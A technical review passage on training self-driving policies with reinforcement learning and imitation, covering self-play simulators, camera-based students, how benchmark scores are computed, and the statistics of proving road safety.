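Much of the difference comes from the test conditions. In the 3-million-km test, every road user was a copy of the policy with cautious weights. Each world had 50 vehicles instead of up to 150, traffic lights followed their normal pattern, and vehicles responded exactly as commanded. The policy made 15 decisions a second, and it received dimensions slightly larger than its vehicle's true size, which added a safety margin. Waymax has busier scenes and drivers that follow other rules. The two results do not show how much of the difference comes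 from the unfamiliar drivers.

### Traffic unlike the policy's own

Distelzweig and colleagues designed their benchmark, BehaviorBench, to test that. As the earlier collision rates showed, their self-play planner did much worse among rule-following drivers than among copies of itself. They tested whether longer training would remove the difference.

The planners trained for 100 billion steps with one of two rewards. The simple reward was for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, and the detailed one added terms such as comfort and lane position. With the simple reward, the collision rate among copies of the planner stayed close to zero throughout training. Among rule-following drivers, which the planner had not met in training, the rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with more training. The detailed reward gave the same pattern with an even larger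 gap, although the fixed part of its collision penalty was six times as large.

These runs used fixed reward weights, so all the drivers in training had the same aims. Gigaflow randomised the weights, which Distelzweig and colleagues regard as a highly effective remedy. But random weights may not be enough without Gigaflow's scale. After 100 billion training steps each, their own policy with random weights caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of interactive scenes with rule-following drivers, compared with 4.0 per cent for the planner with a fixed simple reward. The two policies also differed in their rewards and controls, so the comparison is rough. Gigaflow trained for ten times as many steps, and each step covered three times as much driving time.

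Unfamiliar traffic can lead to collisions even when it is not aggressive. The researchers used the policy with random weights to create aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. The planner with the simple reward caused collisions more often with the cautious drivers (5.1 per cent of interactive scenes) than with the aggressive ones (3.6 per cent).

Combining the learned policy with hand-written rules is a remedy that takes less compute. PDM, a rule-based planner, generates 15 ways to continue along the lane and scores each for safety, progress and comfort. In the hybrid, the car follows the option with the highest score. If all 15 score zero, the learned policy generates eight actions, and the program simulates each for one second and picks the best. The table shows results in the interactive scenes.

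| Planner | Collisions caused, rule-following traffic | Goals reached | Collisions caused, replayed traffic | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 1.7% | 25% | 3.1% | 21% |
| Self-play policy only | 4.0% | 80% | 21.2% | 64% |
| Hybrid | 0.8% | 77% | 11.5% | 70% |

The rules alone were fairly safe but usually got stuck, because PDM cannot change lanes. The hybrid kept most of the learned policy's progress and greatly reduced its collisions. It still caused a collision in more than one in ten scenes with replayed traffic, which cannot react.

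### Half an hour of human driving

Another way to prepare a policy for human traffic is to keep its behaviour close to that of people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how much human driving data this takes. Their reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no terms for speed or right of way.

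They first trained a small network, the anchor, to copy as little as 30 minutes of human driving, which is 200 recordings of nine seconds. They then trained a new policy through self-play with PPO, and added a penalty for departing from the anchor:

penalty = λ × the sum over all actions of τ × log(τ ÷ π)

Here τ is the probability the anchor gives an action, π is the probability the policy gives it, and λ is 0.075. Suppose that, at a junction, the anchor gives waiting a probability of 90 per cent and going 10 per cent. If the policy's probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, the sum is about 0.23. If they are 10 and 90 per cent, it is about 1.76. The program calculates the penalty in the situations the policy gets into, including those missing from the recordings.

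This penalty can change which policy is best, unlike potential-based shaping. It is meant to do so, because many ways of driving earn the same sparse reward but only some suit human traffic.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated recorded human movements.

| Human driving used | Collisions caused | Left the road | Reached goal without either |
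|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

With half an hour of data, the policy caused two-thirds fewer collisions, but it also left the road more often, so the overall success rate barely changed. The best pure imitation model in the comparison trained on 52 days of driving and still caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes.

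The collisions that remained with human data were milder. Of these, 2 per cent changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), compared with 23 per cent of the collisions without human data. In the 10,000 scenes, that is one severe collision with human data and about 50 without it.

Speed explains part of this. The policy finished an episode in 38 steps on average without human data and 64 with it. The discount factor of 0.99 favors faster driving, because a 1-point goal is worth 0.68 at the start if it is 38 steps away and 0.53 if it is 64 steps away. Human data slowed the cars down without a speed limit or a comfort term in the reward.

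The number of different training scenes mattered even more than the human data. The next table shows how often the policies caused collisions in the 200 test scenes where the car's recorded path crossed the most other paths.

| Scenes used in training | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
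| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Going from 10 scenes to 10,000 cut collisions by more than a factor of ten in every column, but adding more brought no clear gain. Every episode was equally short, which supports the suggestion from theory that variety, more than the number of decisions, makes driving hard to learn. Scenes are easy to make because they need only a road layout, starting positions and destinations. Gigaflow had only eight maps but got variety by randomizing starting points, destinations, traffic lights and drivers.

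Tests with replayed traffic probably exaggerate the benefit of human data. The recorded drivers left room for the original car, so a policy that moves at a human pace is more likely to be in that gap. The benefit was smaller with rule-following drivers who reacted to the policy's car. Among policies trained on 50,000 scenes, those without human data caused collisions in 3.8 per cent of the 200 test scenes, those with 30 minutes of it in 2.8 per cent, and those with three hours in 3.6 per cent.

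Policies trained directly against recorded traffic adapt to it, just as self-play policies adapt to their own copies. The policies trained on recordings caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with replayed humans, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the policy controlled every agent.

SPACeR, a 2025 system by Chang and others, had already combined self-play with a human anchor. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, its anchor was a large model trained on all 500,000 Waymo scenes, and it ran so slowly that self-play stopped at a billion steps. The newer system's small anchor allowed 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. SPACeR also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, so it is hard to tell how much of its benefit came from the anchor.

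### Replication and cost

Apple did not release Gigaflow's code, and other researchers took more than a year to reproduce its results. The Tartu planners, for example, ran far more red lights and stop signs than Gigaflow's. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues write that earlier open-source systems lacked the scale and several critical features needed to match Gigaflow. They say some industry teams succeeded, including the developers of TerraZero, a 2026 system whose code is not public.

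OpenGigaflow is their own open version of Gigaflow. It trains only in CARLA maps, as Gigaflow did, and matches the benchmark results of Gigaflow and TerraZero. It also matches the results of *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026), which trained a privileged planner with PPO in interactive versions of recorded traffic.

| System | Hardware | Agent steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 8 graphics processors | 1.2 million |
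| TerraZero | 8 graphics processors | 2.8 million |
| OpenGigaflow | 8 graphics processors | 10.5 million |

At these speeds, a trillion steps would take Gigaflow almost ten days, TerraZero about four days and OpenGigaflow just over one. The processors differ, so better software explains only part of the gain. OpenGigaflow can also run the original training recipe on a single processor.

The replication makes it unlikely that Gigaflow's results depended on a hidden detail of Apple's software. It is not fully independent, because Eugene Vinitsky worked on both systems. It also uses the same kind of benchmark, so it confirms that the method works in simulation but does not show how the policy would drive on a real road.

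### What a simulated kilometre is worth

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare Gigaflow's 3 million km with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. The simulated count is stricter in one respect, because it includes every contact and every departure from the road. But the human drivers faced strangers, bad weather and their own perception errors, while Gigaflow's cars shared the road with cautious copies of themselves.

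The policy is a privileged planner, so it also has no camera that could miss another vehicle. Suppose a real car's cameras missed something and caused a crash once per 100,000 km. Adding that to Gigaflow's crash rate would give one crash per 97,000 km. Making the planner ten times safer would raise the distance only to about 99,700 km. Once planning errors are rare enough, further simulated kilometres of this kind provide almost no information about the safety of the whole car.

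Gigaflow's road users are simplified too. A pedestrian is a small rectangle that moves by the same steering equations as a car, and no vehicle has brake lights or indicators. The policy scored 0.62 on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The human recordings scored 0.72 and agents that never moved scored 0.50, so the measure is a weak test of realism.

The simulated results are better evidence about learning than about safety. They show that PPO can learn to merge, give way and plan around obstacles from a fairly simple reward, if it gets enough varied experience and accurate input. They also make some failures easier to interpret. If a planner knows exactly where unfamiliar drivers are and still collides with them, better cameras would not fix the problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that more self-play also improves end-to-end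 policies.

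## Experiments with camera-based end-to-end driving

Gigaflow and its successors learned to drive from exact positions. A camera-based car must also work out from images where everything is. Each step of practice takes far more computation, because a computer has to render the images and run a larger network on them. Developers therefore must choose which part of an end-to-end system learns by trial and error. Some have trained the whole system this way in a real car. Others add a reward when training a policy that imitates people, or train a privileged teacher that never uses a camera.

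### Eleven attempts in a real car

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a policy in a small electric car on 250 metres of private road. The policy used the image from one camera and the car's speed and steering angle to set the steering and a target speed. The reward at each step was the forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the return roughly measured how far the car drove without help. A takeover carried no explicit penalty beyond the lost future reward.

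A policy that drove straight needed 11 takeovers over the 250 metres. After 35 training episodes, which covered only 299 metres in 37 minutes, the learned policy needed one. Another version also learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and it drove the whole road without a takeover after 11 episodes. Both versions used the same algorithm and road, so the comparison suggests that how the network represents images matters a great deal. However, Kendall and colleagues reported only the best result for each version and tested on the training road.

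Keeping to a lane at no more than 10 km/h suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Failures are frequent at first, but the safety driver prevents any damage, and returning the car to its lane takes about ten seconds. Failures also follow within seconds of the steering that caused them, so the discount factor could be as low as 0.9. At ten decisions a second, that gives a reward three seconds ahead only 4 per cent of its full weight.

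Kendall and colleagues warned that the training signal weakens as the car improves. At 36 km/h, a car that needs help once every 10,000 km produces one takeover every 278 hours. They also noted that an agent with this reward might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic.

### A reward for close calls

A policy can learn ordinary driving through imitation, while the reward teaches it to handle dangers that are rare in recordings of human driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Waymo with more than 160,000 km of human driving in San Francisco. Their policy received objects that the car's perception system had already detected, so the experiment tested planning rather than vision.

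The policy maximised

return + λ × (log-probability of the human driver's actions)

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The two kinds of learning alternated throughout training, with eight reinforcement learning updates for each imitation update. The reward consisted only of penalties. One rose from zero when the car was a metre from another vehicle to 1 point on contact, and a similar one applied near the road edge. With this reward alone, a car could do well by standing still in an empty spot. Imitation gave it a reason to move.

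The researchers used a classifier to rank ten-second scenes by the likelihood of a collision or near miss. The table shows how often policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes hit something or left the road, and how far they travelled compared with the human driver.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
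| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination cut failures in the hardest scenes by 38 per cent compared with closed-loop imitation, which trains the policy in a simulator to resemble the human driver. Both methods expose the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes during training, so the main difference is the explicit reward. The reduction is 55 per cent compared with plain cloning, but that figure includes the benefit of closed-loop training.

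Across all scenes, the combination did no better than closed-loop imitation, and it drove less distance. Falling behind the human driver can cause collisions in this test, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method. The car fell out of step with the recording and was then hit by another vehicle in 15 of the combination's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe.

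The researchers also replaced the distance-based penalties with a reward of −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Failures became more frequent, which fits the theory that a prompt, graded signal is easier to learn from than a rare one.

The choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the reward. A policy trained by cloning on all the data failed in 9.74 per cent of the hardest scenes, while one trained on only the hardest tenth of the data failed in 5.79 per cent, a reduction of 41 per cent. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend scoring each recording by how much it would improve the current policy, based on its danger, rarity and the model's uncertainty about it.

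### Fine-tuning after imitation

More recent systems often finish with reinforcement learning instead of alternating. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that reasons in words as well as planning a path. Its training first improves the model's general understanding of driving images, then teaches it to produce actions. Once the model can drive, the last stage strengthens its reasoning and the alignment of its outputs. This stage builds on methods from language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and from rewards that a program can check.

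Results on nuPlan suggest that fine-tuning of this kind brings modest gains. *DriveZero*, a technical report from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, lists scores for PlannerRFT, a 2026 system that starts with a planner trained by imitation and improves it through closed-loop practice. PlannerRFT scored between 0.1 and 3.0 points higher than Diffusion Planner, a similar planner trained only by imitation. In each of the three sets of scenes, the difference was larger when other vehicles reacted to the car than when they replayed their recorded movements.

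The planner that the Xiaomi team trained from scratch with PPO did better still. It scored 89 on the hardest set with reactive traffic, compared with 72 for PlannerRFT. This shows that a planner does not need to start from human driving when the simulator is fast and the planner receives exact positions. But the two systems differ in much more than their starting point, so the comparison does not show that imitation is a bad way to begin.

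### Practice without new images

A camera-based policy that leaves the recorded path needs images that nobody recorded. PerlAD, the system by Gao and colleagues whose reward covers two seconds, avoids this problem by simulating only positions. Each round of practice works as follows:

1. The network receives real camera images from a recording and chooses a path and a target speed.
2. A simple model of the car's steering and acceleration calculates where that choice would take it.
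3. Another part of the network predicts how nearby road users would respond to the plan.
4. The program checks the simulated movements for collisions and other events, then calculates the reward.

The network learns its path mainly from imitation and its speed mainly from reinforcement learning. It makes one choice per image and receives one score, so the problem is close to a contextual bandit. This removes almost all the difficulty of assigning credit over a long drive, but the network gets no practice in dealing with what the car would see after its own mistake. The rewards also depend on how accurately other drivers are predicted, so if the predicted drivers always gave way, the car would learn to push in.

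On the closed-loop Bench2Drive test, PerlAD had a 10.29 per cent higher driving score than Raw2Drive, an earlier end-to-end system that used reinforcement learning. The two systems have different networks and training methods, so the improvement doesn't measure how much simulating without images helps.

### Parking in a rebuilt garage

Developers can also rebuild a real place in simulation. In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for parking. They recorded garages with handheld devices and used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as many small translucent blobs, to produce images from any position. A policy trained in these scenes then parked a real car, including in extremely narrow mechanical parking slots.

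REAP combines trial and error with a conventional planner that calculates parking paths from geometry. The network sometimes learns by copying the planner's path when there is one, and learns from reward when there isn't. REAP also stores successful, collision-free attempts separately and draws on them throughout training, so the network keeps learning from them even when they are rare.

The collision penalty applies before contact, using the distance to nearby obstacles and the car's predicted movement to penalise actions that bring the car towards a collision. The network therefore receives the penalty while the car can still steer away. This is similar to the time-to-collision penalties that Abouelazm and colleagues recommended.

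The critic receives exact maps of the garage, while the policy that chooses the actions receives only camera images. The maps make the critic's predictions more reliable, and the car does not need them after training because it no longer uses the critic.

Parking has several of the conditions that helped robots learn. The car moves slowly, success is easy to measure, and the simulator can easily return the car to the start. Li and colleagues built their scenes from a limited number of garages. City driving would need many more places and other road users who react realistically.

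### A teacher that knows every position

Rendering realistic images for billions of steps takes a lot of computation, and simple drawings take much less. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* presents Gigapixel, a simulator that draws road users as boxes and lanes as strips. It can produce about 50,000 steps of experience a second on one graphics processor. At the same resolution, its renderer is about 1,000 times faster than that of HUGSIM, a closed-loop test that uses Gaussian splatting to redraw real streets as the car moves.

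Even with images that took little compute to produce, the researchers thought reinforcement learning would require too much compute for a full-sized driving network. It needs a very large number of steps, and every step requires calculations through the whole network. In a test with a small image network, reinforcement learning took about 3,000 times as many steps as learning from a teacher to reach a driving score of 60.

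They therefore trained the system in three stages. First, a small privileged teacher with 2.7 million parameters learned by self-play for 25 billion steps, following Gigaflow's approach. Next, a camera-based student drove all the vehicles in Gigapixel for 150 million steps. In each situation, the program copied the simulator, let the teacher drive on, and gave the student the resulting path as its training target, a form of DAgger. If the student had needed 3,000 times as many steps, one processor running at 50,000 steps a second would have taken more than 100 days.

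The final stage adapted the student to real images. The researchers paired each recorded photograph with Gigapixel's rendering of the same scene. They trained the vision part of the network to produce the same internal features from both, and left the planning part unchanged.

The researchers compared several versions of a student that outputs a single path. All the scores are from HUGSIM.

| Training in Gigapixel | Adaptation to real images | Score |
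|---|---|---|
| Student drives every vehicle | Full method | 33.2 |
| Student drives one vehicle | Full method | 30.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | Full method | 18.6 |
| Student drives every vehicle | No matching of internal features | 18.5 |
| Student drives every vehicle | No matching, planning part also retrained | 15.8 |

The student beat behaviour cloning by 14.6 points. The versions compared share a network design and a method of adaptation, so the difference mostly reflects how the student practised. Letting it practise in situations that its own mistakes led to accounts for 11.5 points, and letting it drive the other vehicles too accounts for the remaining 3.1. But the student never learned from a reward. Reinforcement learning contributed indirectly, by producing a teacher that could supply an action in any of 150 million situations, which no human driver could do.

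Matching the internal features added 14.7 points, about as much as the better form of practice did. Good decisions learned in simulation helped little until the network could recognise the same situations in photographs.

The advantage over imitation was also much smaller when the student instead proposed 64 paths and chose the one with the highest predicted score. It scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. Adding simulated data about recovering from mistakes raised the imitation-trained version's score to 38.1.

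In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the imitation-trained version scored 32.5 and the Gigapixel student 21.6. The researchers found that the imitation-trained car tended to drive fast enough to escape, while the student gave way and often got stuck. Over the whole test, the imitation-trained car collided at an average speed of 19 km/h and the student at 7 km/h.

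### Learning from what the car can see

A privileged teacher can also act on information that is missing from the student's camera images. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van. The teacher brakes because its input includes the pedestrian's position, but the student's camera shows only the van. From such examples, the student might learn to brake for every parked van, or for none.

*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by applying reinforcement learning directly to images, which Gigapixel's developers had thought would take too much compute. Its policy learned by self-play with ordinary PPO, using simple drawings from the car's own viewpoint as input. A faster renderer and a small image network made it feasible to train for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km. At the simulator's top speed of 500,000 steps a second on one processor, this would take about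 28 hours.

The policy drove nearly as well as a privileged version of itself. It did better than privileged policies on road layouts from Waymo's recordings, which it had not seen in training. It also learned to slow down where its view was blocked and speed up once the road was clear. A privileged planner has no reason to learn this, because nothing is hidden from it.

Gigapixel's argument about compute therefore applies to large networks rather than to images in general. But Pictura's policy has driven only in drawings, and Yin and colleagues leave real camera images to future work. The Gigapixel results suggest that moving to real images could matter as much as the training method.

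### One scene, several destinations

DriveZero, the Xiaomi team's system, also has a privileged teacher, but its camera-based student never practises in a simulator. The teacher has 5.7 million parameters and trained for 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, completing about 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving. The student's network is about 60 times larger, which helps explain why only the teacher learned by trial and error.

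The teacher's reward has three parts:

- A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the attempt. Leaving the road also ends it and subtracts about 2 points, depending on speed.
- Reaching a goal for the first time adds 0.5 points.
- At each of the 110 steps, the car can earn up to 1/110 of a point for good driving. As in CaRL, the program multiplies the scores, which here include comfort, speed and distance from the kerb.

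Ignoring discounting, a car that drives perfectly and reaches its goal earns 1.5 points, and a stationary car can earn up to 1. A car that crashes halfway to its goal earns about 0.5 for good driving and loses 1, for a total of about −0.5. The reward therefore ranks success above standing still and standing still above crashing, an order that Knox and colleagues found in only two of nine published rewards. Driving scores better on average than standing still if the car arrives on more than three-quarters of its attempts.

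The researchers trained the student on about 100,000 recorded moments with camera images. For each moment, the teacher received the exact positions and drove on for four seconds in simulation. The student learned to predict the teacher's path from the images. It proposes 64 paths, and a separate part of the network learned to predict each path's score on the benchmark's measures of safety, progress and comfort.

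One experiment kept the network and images the same and changed only the paths that the student copied. The scores are from NAVSIM, which simulates the result of a four-second plan made from real images.

| Paths the student copied | Score |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 93.92 |
| Teacher, same destinations | 93.61 |
| Teacher, varied destinations | 94.41 |

The teacher's paths were slightly worse training examples than the human ones until the researchers varied the destinations. A recording shows only what one driver did, but from the same moment the teacher can demonstrate turning left, turning right and going straight. Reinforcement learning helped here by supplying examples that no recording contained, rather than by driving better in the recorded situations. All three versions also learned to predict the benchmark's scores, which may be why their results differ so little.

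Replacing a general-purpose vision network with one of similar size that the team had trained partly on driving images raised the score by 0.53 points, slightly more than the 0.49 points gained over human paths.

On HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in which the car's mistakes affect what it faces next, DriveZero scored 39.4, compared with 38.5 for Gigapixel's best student. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to DriveZero's training raised its score to 46.6. A student can therefore do well in closed loop without closed-loop training, if it has enough varied examples and can score its own proposals. The two systems use different vision networks, so the results don't show whether closed-loop training would have helped DriveZero as well.

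The Xiaomi team has also tested the teacher in real traffic with a small fleet. In those cars, separate modules detected objects and mapped the road, and the teacher planned from their output. The test therefore provides evidence about the teacher, but not about the camera-based student.

### Imitation without the shortcuts

The best case for imitation is py123d_garage, a camera-based policy that uses no reinforcement learning. The research group KE:SAI released its full recipe in November 2026. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) has the same title as the 2018 experiment, but its "day" refers to computing time on eight graphics processors, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data.

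The recipe addresses two shortcuts that a cloned policy can take. Cars usually keep roughly the same speed from one moment to the next, so the policy can predict most human behaviour by copying the car's current speed. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. If the policy receives target points along its route, it can steer towards them while largely ignoring the road, even when a point lies off it.

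KE:SAI therefore withheld this information at first:

1. In the first stage, the network learned to map the road and locate objects from images. It did not learn to drive.
2. In the second, it learned to imitate human driving and received its current speed, but no target points.
3. In the third, it learned to follow target points while the vision part stayed fixed. The program hid each of the three points 91 per cent of the time, so about 75 per cent of the examples contained none.

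With the same compute, this worked better than providing the target points from the start. The planner also learned to choose one of several possible paths instead of averaging them, which at a fork would steer the car between the two roads.

With a single set of weights, the policy performed about as well on six benchmarks as the best published policies that were also trained without closed-loop fine-tuning or tuning for a particular benchmark. This shows that one imitation policy can work across many tests, but it does not rule out that reinforcement learning could improve it.

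The policy, which has only 68 million parameters, also beat two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo in the AlpaSim simulator. Alpamayo 1 used about 80,000 hours of driving data, more than 40 times as much as the policy did. However, KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of scenes made for AlpaSim, and the models differ in design and purpose. The result is good evidence that careful imitation can make up for having much less data, but it can't show what reinforcement learning contributed to Alpamayo.

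### What a late collision does to a score

All these comparisons depend on how the benchmarks count collisions. Gigapixel's own driving score is the percentage of scenes completed minus the percentages with a collision or a departure from the road, with a minimum of zero. If a scene with a collision counts as incomplete, then in a set of 100 scenes each completed scene adds one point, each crash subtracts one and each scene where the car stays still adds nothing. The score correctly ranks completing a scene above staying still, and staying still above crashing, but a policy that crashes in 10 per cent of scenes and completes the rest still scores 80.

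CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. If the factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.6, a car that hits one and then finishes the route scores 60, while a car that stops permanently halfway without an infraction scores 50.

NAVSIM is stricter within each scene. Its score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

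where "safe distance" means that the car was not about to hit anything. If the car causes a collision with another road user, the first factor is zero and the whole scene scores nothing, however much progress it made. But the benchmark then averages over thousands of scenes. Suppose a policy usually scores 95. A collision in one scene out of 100 lowers its average by 0.95 points, and making 2.3 percentage points more progress in every scene makes up for it. A hundred scenes contain less than seven minutes of driving.

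The human drivers in NAVSIM had no collisions and scored 94.8. DriveZero with the extra simulated scenes scored 95.3, even though it had slightly more collisions (a collision measure of 99.2 instead of 100). Its overall score was higher because it made faster progress, with a progress measure of 92.5 compared with 87.5 for the human drivers.

Averaging scores over short scenes can also hide a failed trip. At 36 km/h, a car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip has driven for 500 seconds, or 125 four-second scenes. If it scored 95 in each of the first 124 and zero in the last, its average would be 94.2, less than one point below that of a trip completed with 95 in every scene.

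The nuPlan score doesn't count red-light violations, so the DriveZero team measured them separately in an experiment with a smaller training setup. Adding a red-light term to the teacher's reward cut violations from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent but lowered the nuPlan score in all six tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Choosing between the two policies by nuPlan score would therefore favour the one that ran more red lights.

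## Evidence from public roads

Driving on public roads tests the whole car in traffic that no researcher designed. But serious crashes there are too rare for a car to learn much from them, or for anyone to measure their rate quickly. By Waymo's own count, its driverless taxis have an injury crash about once every 2.4 million km, which is about once every 2.4 billion decisions for a car that averages 36 km/h and makes ten decisions a second.

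### How far a car must drive to prove itself

A fleet that has driven a long way without a death has not shown that its death rate is zero. If the true rate is r per km, the chance of driving n km without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is 3. A higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. With 95 per cent confidence, therefore,

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

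By the rule of three, a car that completes 1,000 trips without a crash may still have a true crash rate of one trip in 333.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to American roads, where there was one death for every 148 million km driven in 2013. To show that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to cover three times that distance, about 443 million km, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

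Waymo's fleet had driven 437 million km without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly that distance. The company considers this too little to test for a difference in deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

The distance grows if some deaths occur. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet has to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 14 billion km. To show that a car is safer than human drivers, the fleet has to drive

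n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate per km and λ is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If the car is 20 per cent safer, n is about 18 billion km, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

Large improvements take much less driving to detect. At the human rate, a fleet would average about 6.3 deaths in 930 million km, and would have two or fewer only 5 per cent of the time. With a death rate 80 per cent lower, it would have two or fewer 87 per cent of the time. That distance, about twice what Waymo has driven so far, would therefore probably be enough to confirm an improvement that large.

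According to a 2025 message on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list for safety engineers, Kalra and Paddock wrongly ignore everything about a car except the distance it has driven. Developers have other reasons for confidence, and the driving adds to them. Suppose engineers believe that a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous. A clean record over 148 million km is 6.7 times as likely for the safe car as for the dangerous one. Engineers who were 50 per cent confident that the car was safe should now be 87 per cent confident, and those who were 90 per cent confident should now be at 98 per cent. Much of that confidence still comes from what they knew before the driving.

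Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests need no extra driving, but they leave out crashes that only a computer would cause.

### Why rare crashes teach so little

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the rarity of important events is a separate obstacle from the complexity of traffic. A training algorithm adjusts a network by averaging over many recorded moments. When almost all of those moments are uneventful, the random variation they add to the average can hide the effect of the few that matter.

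Suppose one moment in a million is critical and pushes a parameter of the network one unit in the right direction, while every other moment pushes it one unit up or down at random. Over a million moments, the random pushes typically add up to about 1,000 units in one direction or the other, compared with one unit from the critical moment. The useful pushes equal the random total only after about a trillion moments, when both are about a million units. If the algorithm could discard the uneventful moments, it would need only about a million moments to get one useful push without the random ones.

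Liu and Feng proved more generally that if a share ρ of the data is critical and the rest has no effect on average, discarding the rest reduces the variance of the update by a factor of at least 1/ρ. The proof assumes that each sample's contribution to the update is about as large in uneventful moments as in critical ones. This is most realistic early in training, when the network is still close to random. Later, a good critic makes the contributions from uneventful moments much smaller, and methods such as Gigaflow's advantage filtering remove most of them.

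Keeping only the crashes would not work either. Liu and Feng point out that the algorithm also needs near misses, so that it can compare what failed with what succeeded. Much of a crash recording is also uneventful. If the danger began when another car cut in, there is little to learn from the preceding ten minutes.

### Testing cars on critical moments

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to test cars rather than train them. A program controls the surrounding traffic, which mostly behaves like recorded human drivers. At selected moments, a neural network makes one vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

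In one experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and learned with PPO. It received 20 points if the tested car crashed and nothing otherwise, so its reward was sparse and delayed. When it trained on every step, it made no progress. The researchers then kept only the steps at which a crash was possible within a short time, such as one second. This removed 99.3 per cent of the steps, and the network learned to cause crashes.

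The method also joins the remaining steps together, which shortens the delay. If 30 of an episode's 1,000 steps are critical, the final reward passes back through 30 steps instead of 1,000.

Testing a car in unusually dangerous traffic overstates how often it would crash in ordinary traffic. The program corrects for this by weighting each crash by how likely the events leading to it are in ordinary traffic compared with the test. If cutting in is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

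On a simulated two-lane motorway, the researchers needed 190 million tests of 400 metres each to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30 per cent in ordinary traffic. With the new method they needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. Across their experiments, the speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles.

Crash frequency during training was a misleading measure of progress. When the network learned from traffic generated by its own latest version, crashes became more frequent, but the finished test underestimated the car's true crash rate. The researchers wanted an accurate estimate rather than as many crashes as possible, so they collected the data with a fixed policy instead.

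The speed-up applies to measuring safety, and Feng and colleagues left training a safer car this way to future work. The weights depend on an accurate model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the test will underestimate the resulting crashes by half. The track tests are also weak evidence about errors in perception, because a real camera can't see a simulated lorry.

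### Near misses, hard braking and time to collision

Developers can also measure events that are more common than crashes, such as near misses, hard braking and disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Another common measure is time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

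Such signals can help training, as the distance-based penalties in Waymo's 2022 experiment did.

Measures such as time to collision and hard braking are less reliable for predicting crashes. A car following 5 metres behind a lorry at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision, but it will probably crash if the lorry brakes hard. Hard braking may mean that a driver wasn't paying attention, or that an attentive driver avoided hitting a child.

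Disengagements are especially hard to interpret. As evidence that self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers, Feng and colleagues compared one disengagement per 80,000 km for the cars with one crash per 850,000 km for human drivers. They acknowledged criticism that disengagement rates are biased. A more basic problem is that a cautious safety driver may take over many times when no crash would have followed.

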